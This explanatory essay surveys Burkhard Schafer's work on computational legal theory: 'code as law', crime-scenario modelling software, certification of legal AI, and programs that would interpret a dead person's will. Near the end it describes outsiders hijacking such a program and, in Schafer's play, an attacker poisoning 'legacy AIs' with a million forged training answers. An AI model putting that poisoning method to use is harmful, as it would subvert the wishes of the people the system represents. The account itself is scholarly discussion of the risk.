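# Burkhard Schafer on legal reasoning by machines, liability and the regulation of autonomous systems

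## Who Schafer is and what he means by "code as law"

Burkhard Schafer is Professor of Computational Legal Theory at the University of Edinburgh. He works on the use of computers in the justice system, known among lawyers as legal informatics, and on how the law regulates technology. Alone or with co-authors, he has written about software that reconstructs crimes, programs that would interpret a dead person's will, and cars that must obey traffic law. All of this work concerns how much of legal thought a computer can represent and how attempts to represent it affect the law.

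### Career and institutions

Schafer studied theory of science, logic, theoretical linguistics, philosophy and law at Mainz, Munich, Florence and Lancaster, according to his Edinburgh Law School staff profile, *Professor Burkhard Schafer*. He joined the school in 1996, according to the University of Graz's *Burkhard Schafer*. He co-founded and co-directs the Joseph Bell Centre for Legal Reasoning and Forensic Statistics. He also belongs to the expert group of AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI, and chairs its working group on legal technology. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Burkhard Schafer 0001*, lists him with Luciano Floridi and eleven others as an author of the group's 2018 ethical framework.

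His position at SCRIPT, Edinburgh's research centre for intellectual property and technology law, is less clear. His staff profile calls him co-founder and current Director, but the directorship is probably out of date. Edinburgh Law School's profiles *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*, *Dr Smita Kheria* and *Dr Paolo Cavaliere* all give their subjects the title of Co-Director, and Urquhart's is recent enough to mention a book of November 2026. Urquhart was the centre's IT law director from 2021 to 2025, which fits the dates Riseupp's *Distinguished Legal Technology Scholar and AI Ethics Expert* gives for Schafer's directorship, 2010 to 2021, though this course vendor's biography would be weak evidence by itself. Edinburgh Law School's *About the SCRIPT Centre* still lists Schafer among the centre's people but names four others as the founding co-directors.

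Schafer worked on the governance and regulation project of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which funded research on machines that make decisions, from virtual assistants to aircraft autopilots. Subramanian Ramamoorthy of Edinburgh's School of Informatics led the project, and Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation* names Schafer and Urquhart as the co-investigators who led its legal and social research. Schafer's task was to explore how such systems could embody legal norms and human values, and to map existing modes of governance to anticipate new harms. The University of Edinburgh dates the project from November 2020 to July 2024, and Urquhart's profile gives its budget as £3.2 million. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists the project's results, which include papers that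 Schafer wrote with Yiwei Lu and others on legal reasoning for vehicle design.

### What computational legal theory studies

Schafer uses the name of his chair to mean the study of how far a computer can represent legal thought and how technology changes legal ideas such as responsibility. A legal expert system is a program that applies legal rules or expert legal knowledge to the facts of a case. For example, a tenant might answer a dozen questions to find out whether the landlord's notice is valid. Someone must first formalise the rules, which means rewriting them in a precise language that a computer can process. A ban on selling alcohol to minors, for instance, becomes "if age < 18, refuse the sale".

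The alcohol rule is fairly easy to turn into code. Many other rules are harder because of open texture, the vagueness that lets a legal rule cover situations its makers did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example was a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but a judge has to decide, when a case comes up, whether it covers roller skates or an electric scooter that nobody had imagined when the council passed the rule. British drivers' duty to drive with "due care and attention" is open-textured in the same way. Rules also depend on one another, so a definition in one statute can change the effect of another. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), which Schafer wrote with Scott McLachlan, Martin Neil, Kudakwashe Dube and others, argues that this interconnectedness complicates every attempt to put legal knowledge into computable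 form.

Technology also challenges ideas that lawyers use every day, such as liability and legal personhood. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm. It can be civil, as when a shop must compensate a customer who slips on its floor, or criminal, as when a court imprisons someone for causing a death by dangerous driving. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. A supermarket company is a legal person, so an injured customer can sue the company and not only the cleaner.

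Schafer thinks that assessing legal software requires some answer to two old questions of legal philosophy: what we know when we "know the law", and what we should expect of a good justice system. In a 2023 interview with the University of Graz, he said that every application of legal technology "amplifies some aspects of justice and silences others". If he is right, even a program that gives correct answers may be a bad one to use.

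### "Code is law" and "code as law"

The slogan that Schafer argues against comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* in 1999. Lessig argued that law, social norms, prices and the physical layout of a place all constrain what people do, and that online the layout consists of software. A visitor without the password cannot enter a site, whether or not she knows any rule or fears any penalty. Lessig wanted citizens to notice this and argue about it, because programmers and their employers were settling matters of privacy and free speech that legislatures would otherwise have debated in public. Because people had designed the internet, he thought, they could also change its design.

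In the Graz interview, Schafer objects that Lessig's phrase "code is law" makes regulation by software look inevitable, as if somebody had discovered it, like gravity. The phrase also suggests that nothing is lost when a legal rule becomes software, since the two are supposed to be identical. His own phrase, "code as law", presents the link between them as a decision. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's idea that one thing can "count as" another, as a slip of printed paper counts as money because people treat it as money. Code counts as law only if people decide that it should, and that decision may be good for one purpose and very bad for another. He compares turning law into code to translation, which is always possible, even trivially, but the translator loses some of the original meaning and adds nuances of her own.

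The charge that the slogan implies inevitability does not hold against Lessig himself, because his case for political argument about code assumes that people choose it. Schafer partly concedes this when he calls the implication "probably" unintentional. The charge that the slogan hides a loss is stronger. Lessig knew that software can forbid more than the law does, and he worried about copy protection that blocks lawful copying, but the slogan equates code with law and so obscures the difference. Schafer makes that difference a subject for research, which would establish exactly what is lost in translating law into code and then decide whether, and under what conditions, we can do without it.

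Suppose the law requires a shopkeeper to take reasonable care that customers do not slip. A developer writing a compliance program cannot just enter "reasonable", so she picks a threshold and treats the shopkeeper as in breach if the floor was last inspected more than 30 minutes ago. The program keeps part of the legal rule, since a shop that never inspects its floor fails under both. But it ignores the circumstances. If an employee sees spilt oil five minutes after an inspection and walks past it, most judges would call that careless, but the program reports no breach. A village shopkeeper who has had one customer all morning and last looked 40 minutes ago fails the test, though hardly anyone would blame him. The program also adds a 30-minute cutoff that no court ever set, which gives shopkeepers a reason to keep a tidy inspection log instead of watching the floor.

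A better formula, proposed by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, treats a person as careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm times its size, or B < P × L. A program could compute that, and would give the right answer about the spilt oil, since mopping takes a minute and a fall is likely. But someone still has to put a figure on L, the harm from a broken hip. A court does this for one case after hearing both sides, while a developer does it once for every shop that buys the software.

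Some scholars see much less distance between legal text and code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) finds a "nearly exact analogy" between them because programmers and lawyers both get things done with words. The right words make a computer act, or change somebody's rights and obligations. The paper's example is M++, a programming language for tax rules. Its designers treat the tax code as a program that lawyers and accountants "execute", and they reproduce it section by section and clause by clause. This view suits tax law because so much of it is already arithmetic. M++ is good evidence that the loss can be small where a rule already resembles code, but it is little evidence about terms like "reasonable care". Even if the copy is faithful, somebody still has to decide whether the program's output should bind a taxpayer when it conflicts with the statute.

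Others in the field use similar terms. In *Chapter 4*, COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, considers under what conditions legal technologies could or should qualify as law, meaning that they legitimately produce legal effect. In its work on "rules as code", the practice of writing legal rules in a form that machines can execute, COHUBICOL places such systems on a spectrum from "text-driven legality" to "code-driven legalism", and sees new problems as they move towards the code-driven end. Schafer's phrase also appears in the subtitle of Laurence Diver's *Digisprudence: Code as Law Rebooted*, part of the Future Law series that Schafer edits with Edina Harbinja.

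### The return of the Golem

If formalising a rule involves choices, it matters who makes them. Schafer takes this up in a book chapter, *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem* (2023), which questions the common belief that AI built on hand-written rules is safer than machine learning. "Good old-fashioned" AI works with rules that people write by hand. The chapter traces it to the 1980s, and many legal apps and chatbots still use it. Machine learning systems extract patterns from large numbers of examples, and often even their makers cannot explain a particular answer. People who fear a "black box society", in which they live under decisions they cannot inspect, therefore tend to prefer hand-written rules.

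Schafer doubts that they are as innocent as they look. He argues that formalising the law already rests on normative decisions and value commitments, which "can't simply be left to software developers". The Golem of his title is a clay figure from Jewish legend. A rabbi brings it to life with sacred words, and in many versions it follows its orders too literally. Schafer uses the legend to trace some of the decisions that makers of any legal technology face, and sets out what an ethically responsible theory of formalisation would need.

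The 30-minute threshold is a decision of this kind. The developer has shifted the cost of some accidents from shops to customers without a mandate from anybody. Anyone can read the line of code, but it does not show that a court might have preferred 10 minutes, or why the developer chose 30.

Even so, mistakes are generally easier to find and correct in hand-written rules than in a system that has learned from past judgments. A critic who suspects the threshold can find the line that sets it, ask who wrote it, show that it conflicts with decided cases and demand another number. In a learned system, the corresponding choice is spread across the selection of cases, the labels and the training objective. The advantage shrinks as programs grow, because ten thousand interlocking rules are much harder to read than one. Being able to find and correct the threshold also does not show that the developer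 had any right to choose it, and on that point Schafer's argument applies in much the same way to hand-written rules and machine learning.

### Standards, trustworthy AI and the singularity

Schafer's views on regulation come mostly from the same Graz interview, which Edinburgh Law School announced on 23 November 2023 in *Professor Burkhard Schafer interviewed by the University of Graz, Austria*. Austrian Standards International had funded his research stay there, and his subject was technical standards, which are documents that set out how to build, describe or test a product. Schafer said that legislators increasingly rely on them, most recently in what was then the proposed EU AI Act, but that law schools do not normally teach students to read them and legal theorists have given them almost no thought.

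According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, AI providers do not have to follow harmonised European standards, but those that do enjoy a legal presumption of compliance, which is impractical for most firms to ignore. The drafting committee, JTC21, was due to deliver its AI standards by August 2025, but it was clear beforehand that it would miss the deadline.

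Schafer's own example comes from property law. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that people trade as a token of ownership. He reads the Law Commission for England and Wales's proposals on digital assets as essentially giving additional legal significance to ERC-721, a private standard for such tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. This is an almost literal case of code counting as law because someone decides that it should. Scotland, whose property law owes more to Roman law than England's does, would then have to decide whether to follow.

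His remark about neglect is now slightly out of date. An academic commentary on the AI Act has a chapter on the subject, *Standards, certificates, registration* (2026), so lawyers working on the Act, at least, have started to pay attention.

He was harsher about the AI summit that the British government held in November 2023. He found it "in equal parts disheartening and worrying" that talk of "trustworthy" AI reduced the problem to narrow engineering questions that slightly better computing techniques could in principle solve. That may be a fair criticism of the summit, but it is too sweeping for research under the same label, some of which is his own. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, also covers co-design, accountability and governance.

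He then dismissed "equally misguided fearmongering" about a future "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. He gave no argument. His history may explain the attitude. He calls himself a veteran of at least one "AI winter", when the label became so toxic that funding and jobs vanished and whole research groups dropped it, and he holds that most problems of new technology are variants of very old ones. The best reply is that AI systems already help with the research that produces their successors, and laboratories can measure how much this speeds up the work. A large enough speed-up would leave legislators and courts less time for the careful decisions Schafer wants from them, even without a singularity.

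His later work addresses more immediate problems. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer is collaborating on a research project* (2024) reports that when he joined a project about generative AI in research in February 2024, he spoke of "question marks" over how defamation and data protection law should apply to the "statements" such systems produce. For 2025, dblp lists four papers he co-authored, on explanations from medical AI, children's views on fair data use in education, the risks of sharing information online, and adapting autonomous vehicles to different countries' laws.

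## Software that reconstructs crimes, and algorithms in court

### Settling on a suspect too early

The Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six each spent more than a decade in prison for bombings they had not committed. After a series of such cases, the British government set up the Runciman Commission in 1991, and researchers studied how investigations go wrong. They repeatedly found that detectives had decided early who was guilty and then looked for evidence against that person. Jeroen Keppens, a computer scientist, and Schafer began to design software to counter this habit while working at the Joseph Bell Centre in Edinburgh. *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling* (2006) is their fullest account of the software.

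Keppens and Schafer accept that detectives need a theory to investigate, but object when they settle on one too soon and keep to it despite contrary evidence. People prefer information that confirms what they already believe, and police culture makes this worse by treating a conviction as the sign of a solved case. *Using the box to think outside it* (2003) gives the example of an officer who suspects suicide. He asks the relatives whether the dead man was depressed, but not whether he was unusually happy, so they remember his bad days.

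The same paper describes a homeowner found dead in his second-floor flat with blunt-force injuries. The window is broken and there is a stepladder outside. Most people would suspect a burglary gone wrong, but he may have been doing DIY when the ladder collapsed, so that he hit the floor and the ladder went out through the window. Finding his fingerprints on the ladder would make an accident more likely, though a burglar wearing gloves could have taken it from his shed. In that case, the shed may have a broken lock, which investigators can check for.

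### Building rival scenarios from fragments

A conventional expert system would need rules about ladders and windows, but Keppens and Schafer remark that there is no discipline of "ladderology" to supply them. A program that looks up similar past cases would also do badly, because homicides are so rare compared with fatal accidents that it would favour an accident almost every time.

Their solution was to store events instead of whole crimes. Even in a unique murder, asphyxiation can cause the same small red spots in the eyes, called petechiae, as in a suicide. The program therefore has a library of "scenario fragments", which are causal rules in three parts. One rule is roughly that *if* an injury killed someone and there is a medical examiner, and *assuming* that the examiner investigates the cause of death and gets it right, *then* there will be a report naming that injury. Because of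 the "assuming" part, the program treats even an official report as something to explain, since it could also come from a careless doctor or one hiding his own crime. The library also lists inconsistencies, such as a man both hanging himself and being hanged by someone else.

In the authors' main example, police find the body of John Doe hanging from a rope. The program then goes through four steps:

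1. It records the body as evidence, together with facts that nobody disputes, such as that Quincy is a medical examiner.
2. It works backwards to possible causes. John Doe may have killed himself, someone may have hanged him, or he may have died by accident while restricting his breathing for sexual pleasure. The search stops at assumptions that need no further cause, for instance that he was suicidal.
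3. It works forwards from each cause to other traces. If he was suicidal, a psychologist who reads his diary and talks to his family may find signs of it. If a killer overpowered him, he may have defensive wounds.
4. It applies the list of inconsistencies and throws out every combination that contradicts itself.

The backward step is abductive reasoning, which goes from evidence to the hypotheses that could explain it. Throughout, the program records the smallest sets of assumptions from which each statement follows. For "the death was suicide", one such set is {John Doe was suicidal, John Doe hanged himself}. A hypothesis stays open as long as at least one consistent set of assumptions leads both to it and to all the evidence. Here suicide, homicide and accident all stay open.

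An officer can also ask the program questions. Suppose she finds a knife near the body and wonders whether it rules out an accident. The program searches for a scenario of accidental death that includes a knife and finds one, in which John Doe had meant to use it to cut himself down.

Such a search is most useful where a profession tends to see only its own kind of case. In another example, a baby with bruises has died of bleeding under the membrane that covers the brain. A social worker may well suspect abuse. The program also finds another possible explanation, a shortage of collagen, which weakens blood vessels and bones and could explain both the bleeding and the bruises. It also suggests a test for the shortage.

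### Which test to run next

Logic alone can deal with an alibi, because if Jones was in another town when somebody stabbed Smith, he did not do it, regardless of where his fingerprints were found. Most findings are less decisive. Fibres on a window frame, for example, make a burglary more likely but don't prove it. Police forces also have to pay for laboratory tests, so they need to know which are worth the money. Keppens, Shen and Schafer therefore added probabilities in *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation* (2005), and Shen, Keppens and colleagues developed the idea at greater length in *A scenario-driven decision support system for serious crime investigation* (2007). The program now also turns its scenarios into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables used to compute how evidence about some changes the probability of others.

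Take a blood test for anaesthetic in the hanging case. A killer might have drugged John Doe, and he might have drugged himself before a suicide, but a man who expected to survive had little reason to. The network puts the chance of finding anaesthetic at 17%, and the result would change the probabilities like this:

| | Before the test | Anaesthetic found | None found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
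| Suicide | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Accident | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

(Both papers print the "before" figures for suicide and accident the other way round, but only this order fits the other two columns.)

Before the test, the odds of homicide against accident are 2 to 3. If the laboratory finds anaesthetic, the odds rise to almost 4 to 1. If it finds none, they fall only to 1 to 2. The figures imply that anaesthetic is found in about 30% of homicides and 6% of accidents, so finding it multiplies the odds by more than five.

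To compare tests, the program uses entropy, a measure of how widely belief is spread over the hypotheses:

ε(H) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain. In this case it is 1.53 before the blood test, 1.38 if the laboratory finds anaesthetic and 1.51 if it does not. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.17 × 1.38 + 0.83 × 1.51 = 1.49. So the test is not expected to help much, mainly because it will probably find no anaesthetic.

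If anaesthetic is found, the program ranks the next steps. Analysing the knot should remove 29% of the remaining entropy, examining the body 19% and searching for a cutting instrument 14%. Checking the eyes for petechiae removes none, since all three kinds of hanging can cause them. The officer still chooses the next step, because some evidence perishes quickly and some searches need a warrant.

Shen and colleagues insist that these numbers are for finding evidence, not for weighing it in court. The numbers depend on starting probabilities, such as how likely John Doe was to have had a dangerous sexual habit, and Shen and colleagues leave such judgements to the court. This is sensible, but the numbers can still affect the trial. If a low ranking leads the police to skip a test, the jury never hears what the test would have found.

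### What they built and what they left untested

Keppens and Schafer built a working prototype. The user picks the evidence from menus, and the program shows each scenario either as a short list of assumptions or as a full causal diagram. In 2003 they had checked it only on their own example, and they wrote that a proper evaluation would need a real problem. By 2007 the network for the hanging case had 43 variables, but the case was still invented. Keppens and colleagues call its probabilities "arbitrarily chosen", and the 2007 paper gives the same results. None of these four papers reports a trial with detectives or a test on old cases, so they don't show whether the program would help anyone keep an open mind for longer.

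Speed could also be a problem. The computing time grows exponentially with the length of the longest causal chain. Keppens and Schafer think this is manageable because real chains have a one- or two-digit number of steps, but that range is too wide to be reassuring. If each step only doubled the time, a chain of 40 steps would take about a billion times as long as one of 10.

Teaching may be a better first use for this software, because a student who sees an explanation she had missed learns something even if the program has missed another. *Thinking with and outside the box* (Schafer, Keppens and Shen, 2007) discusses computer support for courses on evidence.

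### The limits of stored knowledge

The program can combine only what somebody has put into its library. In the 2006 version, the only possible cause of defensive wounds is an attacker trying to overpower the victim in order to murder him, so the program recommends looking for such wounds as a good way to tell murder from suicide. But suppose John Doe had been in a fight outside a pub the night before he hanged himself. His wounds would then point to murder, and the program would offer no innocent explanation, because nobody had written one. An officer who trusted it would make the mistake it was meant to prevent. Keppens and Schafer admit that this library is incomplete and that their way of choosing evidence depends on knowing all the reasonable causes.

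Their main reply is that events recur much more often than whole crimes do. If a death raises four questions and the library has five possible answers to each, 20 fragments give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, most of which nobody needs to have thought of. This is a good answer to the worry about unusual combinations, but it does not help when the library lacks a necessary fragment.

The researchers tried several ways to narrow the gap. The 2007 version also looks for innocent causes of evidence that the police have not yet collected. For example, gunpowder on a suspect's hands might come from hunting, but the program can find this explanation only if its library has a fragment about hunting. Keppens and colleagues show how to add a hypothesis that is true whenever all the others are false. This makes the list formally complete, but "something else happened" predicts no particular trace, so the program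 cannot use it to work out where to look for evidence.

Keppens and Schafer also worked on unidentified suspects. Defence lawyers often argue that somebody else committed the crime, and Keppens and Schafer thought in *Murdered by persons unknown* (2004) that their existing approach might miss distinctions that matter to such arguments. In *Assumption Based Peg Unification for Crime Scenario Modelling* (2005), they proposed a method based on "pegs", which are placeholders for people or things whose identity is still open. For example, the stranger a neighbour heard and the stranger who left a fibre may be one person or two.

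The 2006 paper is too generous in calling such systems "unaffected by institutional or emotional bias". A program does not get carried away by the excitement of an investigation, but its fragments and probabilities come from experienced investigators and reflect their blind spots.

Today a language model could supply much of this knowledge. *BALAR* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to act as an experienced detective and rate how likely each suspect is to be the murderer. Nobody has to write fragments about ladders, because the model has learned about them from its training data. But the prompt includes a list of suspects, so at that stage a murderer who is not on the list gets no rating. A rating of "likely" on its own is also much harder for a defence lawyer to challenge than a chain of causes, which can be attacked link by link.

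### Certification and explanation

In 2018 Schafer gave evidence on algorithms in the justice system to a commission of the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors. He drew on a recent report for the German Ministry of Justice about algorithms and consumer protection law. According to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer gives evidence to Law Society of England and Wales* (2018), he discussed whether legal AI could be certified in the same way as human lawyers, and what this would mean for the Law Society and the insurers who cover lawyers' mistakes. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Schafer speaks at Artificial Intelligence in Legal Services Summit* (2019) lists him as one of the expert witnesses for the report on AI in the justice system that the Law Society presented to the Lord Chancellor in June 2019. He has also sat on the panel that accredits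 legal technologists for the Law Society of Scotland, according to Girona Evidence Week's *Schafer, Burkhard*.

The comparison with lawyers has some merit. Examiners cannot see how a law student thinks, so they set her problems and mark the answers, and they could do much the same with a program whose workings nobody understands. An insurer would want to know how often the program is wrong before covering it. But a software update can make last year's test results worthless, while a lawyer's abilities do not change so suddenly. A fault in a popular program also affects everyone who relies on it, while a bad lawyer harms only her own clients.

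A defendant also cannot learn from certification why a program rated him as dangerous. The AI4People framework of 2018, which Schafer co-wrote, goes further by adding "explicability" to four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just). Explicability requires that people can understand how a system works and that somebody is accountable for how it works. The framework recommends that individuals be able to get a clear, factual explanation of how a system reached a decision, especially when the outcome is bad for them, and that courts be able to examine such decisions.

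On this view transparency is necessary but not enough, which fits the doubt in Schafer's Golem chapter about rules that anyone can read. Suppose a court refuses a man bail partly because of a risk score, and the published formula adds two points for being unemployed. He knows why his score is high, but he still needs to find out who decided that unemployment should count, and to have a judge who can disregard it.

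Shen and colleagues also want police officers to be able to justify their choice of tests on scientific grounds as well as by cost, since a prosecution may fail if, merely to save money, the police skipped a test that could have cleared the suspect. A printout of John Doe's rival scenarios, with the tests that nobody ran, would be very useful to a defence lawyer.

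## Software that interprets a dead person's will, and the legal status of machines

### Why the computer judge failed

Early researchers in legal AI wanted to build a "computer judge" that would decide cases by applying general rules to the facts. After a period of self-criticism in the 1980s and 1990s, most of them settled for programs that help a lawyer check an argument. In *ZombAIs*, Schafer (2010) explains what had gone wrong and suggests that such a program might still be good at interpreting a dead person's will.

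Many legal rules are open-textured, so someone has to interpret them. Judges do this partly by appealing to values, both their own and those implicit in the legal system. Facts are open to interpretation too, and the way a lawyer describes them often settles the legal question in advance. For example, if a park bans vehicles, a lawyer who calls an electric scooter a "motor vehicle" in her statement of the facts has already partly applied the ban.

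Lawyers also disagree about the answers. When an appeal court splits three to two, the opposite result was also legally possible. A programmer then has to choose whose knowledge to put into the machine, and nobody can say for certain when its output is correct. Researchers could test whether it predicts the decisions of real judges, but they would need many examples, and Schafer points out that few are available. Courts do not publish most of their decisions, appeal courts hear only some cases, and their reasoning is often unclear. The program would also have to predict the moral and political convictions of future judges.

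Split-Up is an Australian program that predicts how a court would divide a couple's property on divorce. Schafer attributes its success to its subject. It learned from ordinary trial decisions, which are plentiful, rather than from appeal judgments about the meaning of words. The main difficulty in such cases is the number of relevant factors, such as what each spouse contributed to buying the house, and computers are good at keeping track of those. The rules also often call for arithmetic. Because the answer is a share of the property, it makes sense to ask for an average.

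Suppose ten judges would each give a wife between 50% and 70% of the property, and 60% on average. A forecast of 60% is never wrong by more than ten points, and it helps her decide whether to settle. But if the same judges split five to five on whether a scooter is a vehicle, the average is half a vehicle, which is not a possible ruling. Even Split-Up is sold only as a decision support tool, because the judge in a real case may be far from average.

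Part of this diagnosis is out of date. Language models learn what words mean from large amounts of ordinary text, so a shortage of published judgments no longer prevents a program from reading a vague rule sensibly. But judges still disagree, so it is still hard to decide what to mark the program's answers against.

### Training a program on one person

Schafer avoids the disagreement by looking for rules with a single author, whose own opinion settles what they mean. Private law has many such rules, since it lets people make their own in contracts and wills. While the testator (the person who makes a will) is alive, anyone can ask him what he meant. After his death, a program that had learned his views could answer in his place. A program could do the same for a living will, in which people set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer communicate.

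Schafer borrows the idea from speech recognition. A bank's automated phone line has to work for any caller, so it recognises only a few words, such as "overdraft" and "mortgage". The dictation software of the time served one user, who trained it on his accent by reading test sentences aloud. It could then handle a much larger vocabulary with fewer mistakes. The computer judge was supposed to work for every judge and every law, like the phone line, whereas a program for wills would have to interpret only its owner's words.

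The testator would start by answering standard questions, such as whether nature matters more than nurture, and moral dilemmas, such as whether he would save a relative or a friend from a burning building. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, would learn from his answers. It would then answer new questions, and he would correct it until he thought it good enough to represent him. He could supply as many examples as he was willing to, and nobody would be better able to judge them. Older research on legal AI could provide the logic for applying rules to facts.

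In Schafer's main example, a man leaves his property to "my grandchildren". After his death, the family discovers that his son had kept an illegitimate child secret. A judge deciding whether the man meant to include this child would have to speculate from whatever evidence of his beliefs survives, while the program would have his answers to perhaps hundreds of questions about blood ties, marriage and loyalty.

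An English judge could draw on two statutes. Under the Family Law Reform Act 1987, "grandchildren" in a will includes those whose parents never married, unless the will shows a contrary intention. Under the Administration of Justice Act 1982, the court may hear evidence of what the testator intended if his wording is ambiguous, which might already leave some room for the program's answer.

However, what the man meant by the word may differ from what he would have wanted had he known about the child. He did not know about the child when he made the will, so he may not have meant the word to include or exclude the child. The program predicts what he would have wanted. Courts are wary of going that far, because they would be replacing his will with one he might have made had he known more.

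### How accurate is accurate enough?

Schafer thinks it would be "trivially possible" to measure how well the program predicts its owner, by counting right and wrong answers during training. The counting is indeed easy. Suppose the testator sets 200 practice questions and the program gets 170 right, or 85%. If they were a random sample of the questions that might come up, the usual margin of error would put its real accuracy between about 80% and 90%. But a grandchild nobody knew about is not a random draw from the questions he thought of asking. The same 170 right answers could break down like this:

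| Practice questions | Asked | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters, such as dividing savings | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Family secrets | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

On these figures, the program is less reliable than a coin toss on the question of the hidden grandchild. If the testator had set no questions about family secrets, the family would not have the 40% figure as a warning. Schafer expects choosing suitable questions to be the greatest technical problem, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about measuring the result.

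He also suggests that a court might require the program to be "better than chance", and he treats this as meeting the civil standard of proof, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, a claim must be more than 50% likely to be true. With two equally likely answers, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the two requirements are roughly the same. They differ when there are more answers. If the hidden grandchild might get a full share, half a share, a fixed sum or nothing, guessing is right only 25% of the time. A program that is right 40% of the time is much better than chance, but its answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

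Schafer gives a more useful test in the same passage. In theory, he writes, the program would already be a success if it predicted its owner better than a judge who had only the text of the will. The testator could check this while alive by giving a lawyer the will and the same 200 questions. The program would be worth buying, at least for questions of that sort, if the lawyer got 150 right, but not if she got 180 right.

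A language model would need far fewer training questions, since it has already been trained on how most people use the word "grandchildren", and this man's answers would need to show only where he differs. Where he had told it nothing, it would probably answer according to what most people want, and that answer would sound just as personal as one based on what he had said.

### Hacked, out of date and too powerful

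The title of the 2010 paper comes from a worry that outsiders could take over the program and turn it into a "ZombAI", which would appear to represent its owner while they controlled it.

An AI likeness can attribute words to a dead person without anyone hacking it. In May 2025, an Arizona court sentencing the man who had shot Christopher Pelkey watched a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke to the man about forgiveness. Pelkey's sister had written the words. She knew him well and the court knew the video was artificial, but the video contained no evidence of his views beyond what she could have said in her own voice. Schafer's program might have no face or voice, but its answers would rest on what its owner had told it himself. For people who want neither a likeness nor such a program, researchers have suggested a "Do not bot me" clause in wills, as the Law Society of Scotland's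 *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023) reports.

The program also relies on the assumption that its owner's moral preferences stay the same and only circumstances change. Schafer calls this "highly unrealistic". A man who trained his program at 50 might have changed his views on illegitimate children by the time he died at 85.

Schafer changed the design in *On Living and Undead Wills* (2020), his chapter in *Future Law*, a collection he edited with Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja. The earlier design was meant to preserve a testator's intentions as they stood, whereas the program in the chapter continues to learn after its owner's death. The chapter also looks at why people make wills, including the wish to be remembered. Schafer models "family AIs" on the *lares et penates*, the guardian spirits of a household in Roman religion. He warns that technology could turn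 everyone into "digital pharaohs", whose pyramids of data the next generation would have to look after.

Continued learning keeps the program up to date, but it removes what made the original idea attractive, because the owner is no longer there to check the answers. The new examples would come from whoever talks to the program, most likely the owner's heirs, who have an interest in what it learns. A grandson who told it about his money troubles every evening might end up with a more generous trust fund. A program that stopped learning when its owner died would go out of date, but it would still reflect his views.

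Attackers can also exploit an open channel for learning. In Schafer's play *Digital Pharaohs*, most people have such "legacy AIs", and an expert explains on television how someone has broken into them. She says people answer at most about 20 training questions a day, or 73,000 in ten years. An attacker who forges a million answers, all generous to "Save the Penguins", can therefore outweigh a lifetime of real ones.

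The play is mainly about another objection from 2010, that society may not want the dead to have so much control over the present. Schafer noted in the paper that this conflict grows with time, so whoever interprets a will has to balance respect for the past with the needs of the living. In the play, the whole world is about to vote on deleting every legacy AI 20 years after its owner's death. Dolasilla is in favour. A dead uncle's program has put a cleaning contract on a blockchain, where nobody can change it, so a robot vacuum cleaner keeps driving her and her husband out of their kitchen. If they overrule the program, they may lose their allowance. Her husband, Dwyfan, replies that the programs only give advice. He fled the flooded Isle of Lewis as a child, and the programs of his dead mother and grandparents are among the few left with whom he can speak Gaelic. Schafer leaves the result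 of the vote open.

Dwyfan's point about advice is weak, since advice that decides who gets the money is hard to refuse. His point about the language is much better, and it does not depend on the money. He says he would not mind if the dead lost their property. A law could end a program's influence over the trust after 20 years and still let him talk to the program.

The lawyer Catanzaro warns in *Algorithm Dead Hands* that software interpreting a dead person's will could give the dead lasting control over land and wealth. The common law was traditionally hostile to owners who tried to tie up property long after their deaths. Modern reforms have weakened this hostility, and Catanzaro argues that the reformers did not foresee software that keeps carrying out a dead owner's intentions.

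### A recording, a representative or a person?

Lawyers had already argued about the status of software that makes contracts online. Some writers held that a program must be a legal person to make a valid offer. Others thought that it only delivers its owner's will, as a letter does. Nobody thinks a vending machine needs rights for a customer to own the chocolate it sells, but the question is harder when a program negotiates a price its owner never considered.

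The program for wills is hard in the same way, because the family needs it precisely in situations the testator did not foresee. Schafer accepts this, but still finds it "more appropriate, if less spectacular" to treat the program as a new way to record a person's wishes. That description does not quite fit the technology, since a recording cannot answer a question nobody had thought of. Elsewhere in the paper, Schafer also describes a testator who entrusts the program to act as his "legal representative".

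It makes more sense as a rule for courts. A judge can weigh a record against other evidence and reject it, whereas a representative's decision might bind the family. Schafer said something similar much later, in the 2023 Graz interview, when he said that code counts as law only if people decide that it should. Personhood would become a real issue if the program ran a trust by itself. A trustee owns the trust's property and is liable for mismanaging it, so only a legal person can be one. On Schafer's view, a human trustee could consult the program instead.

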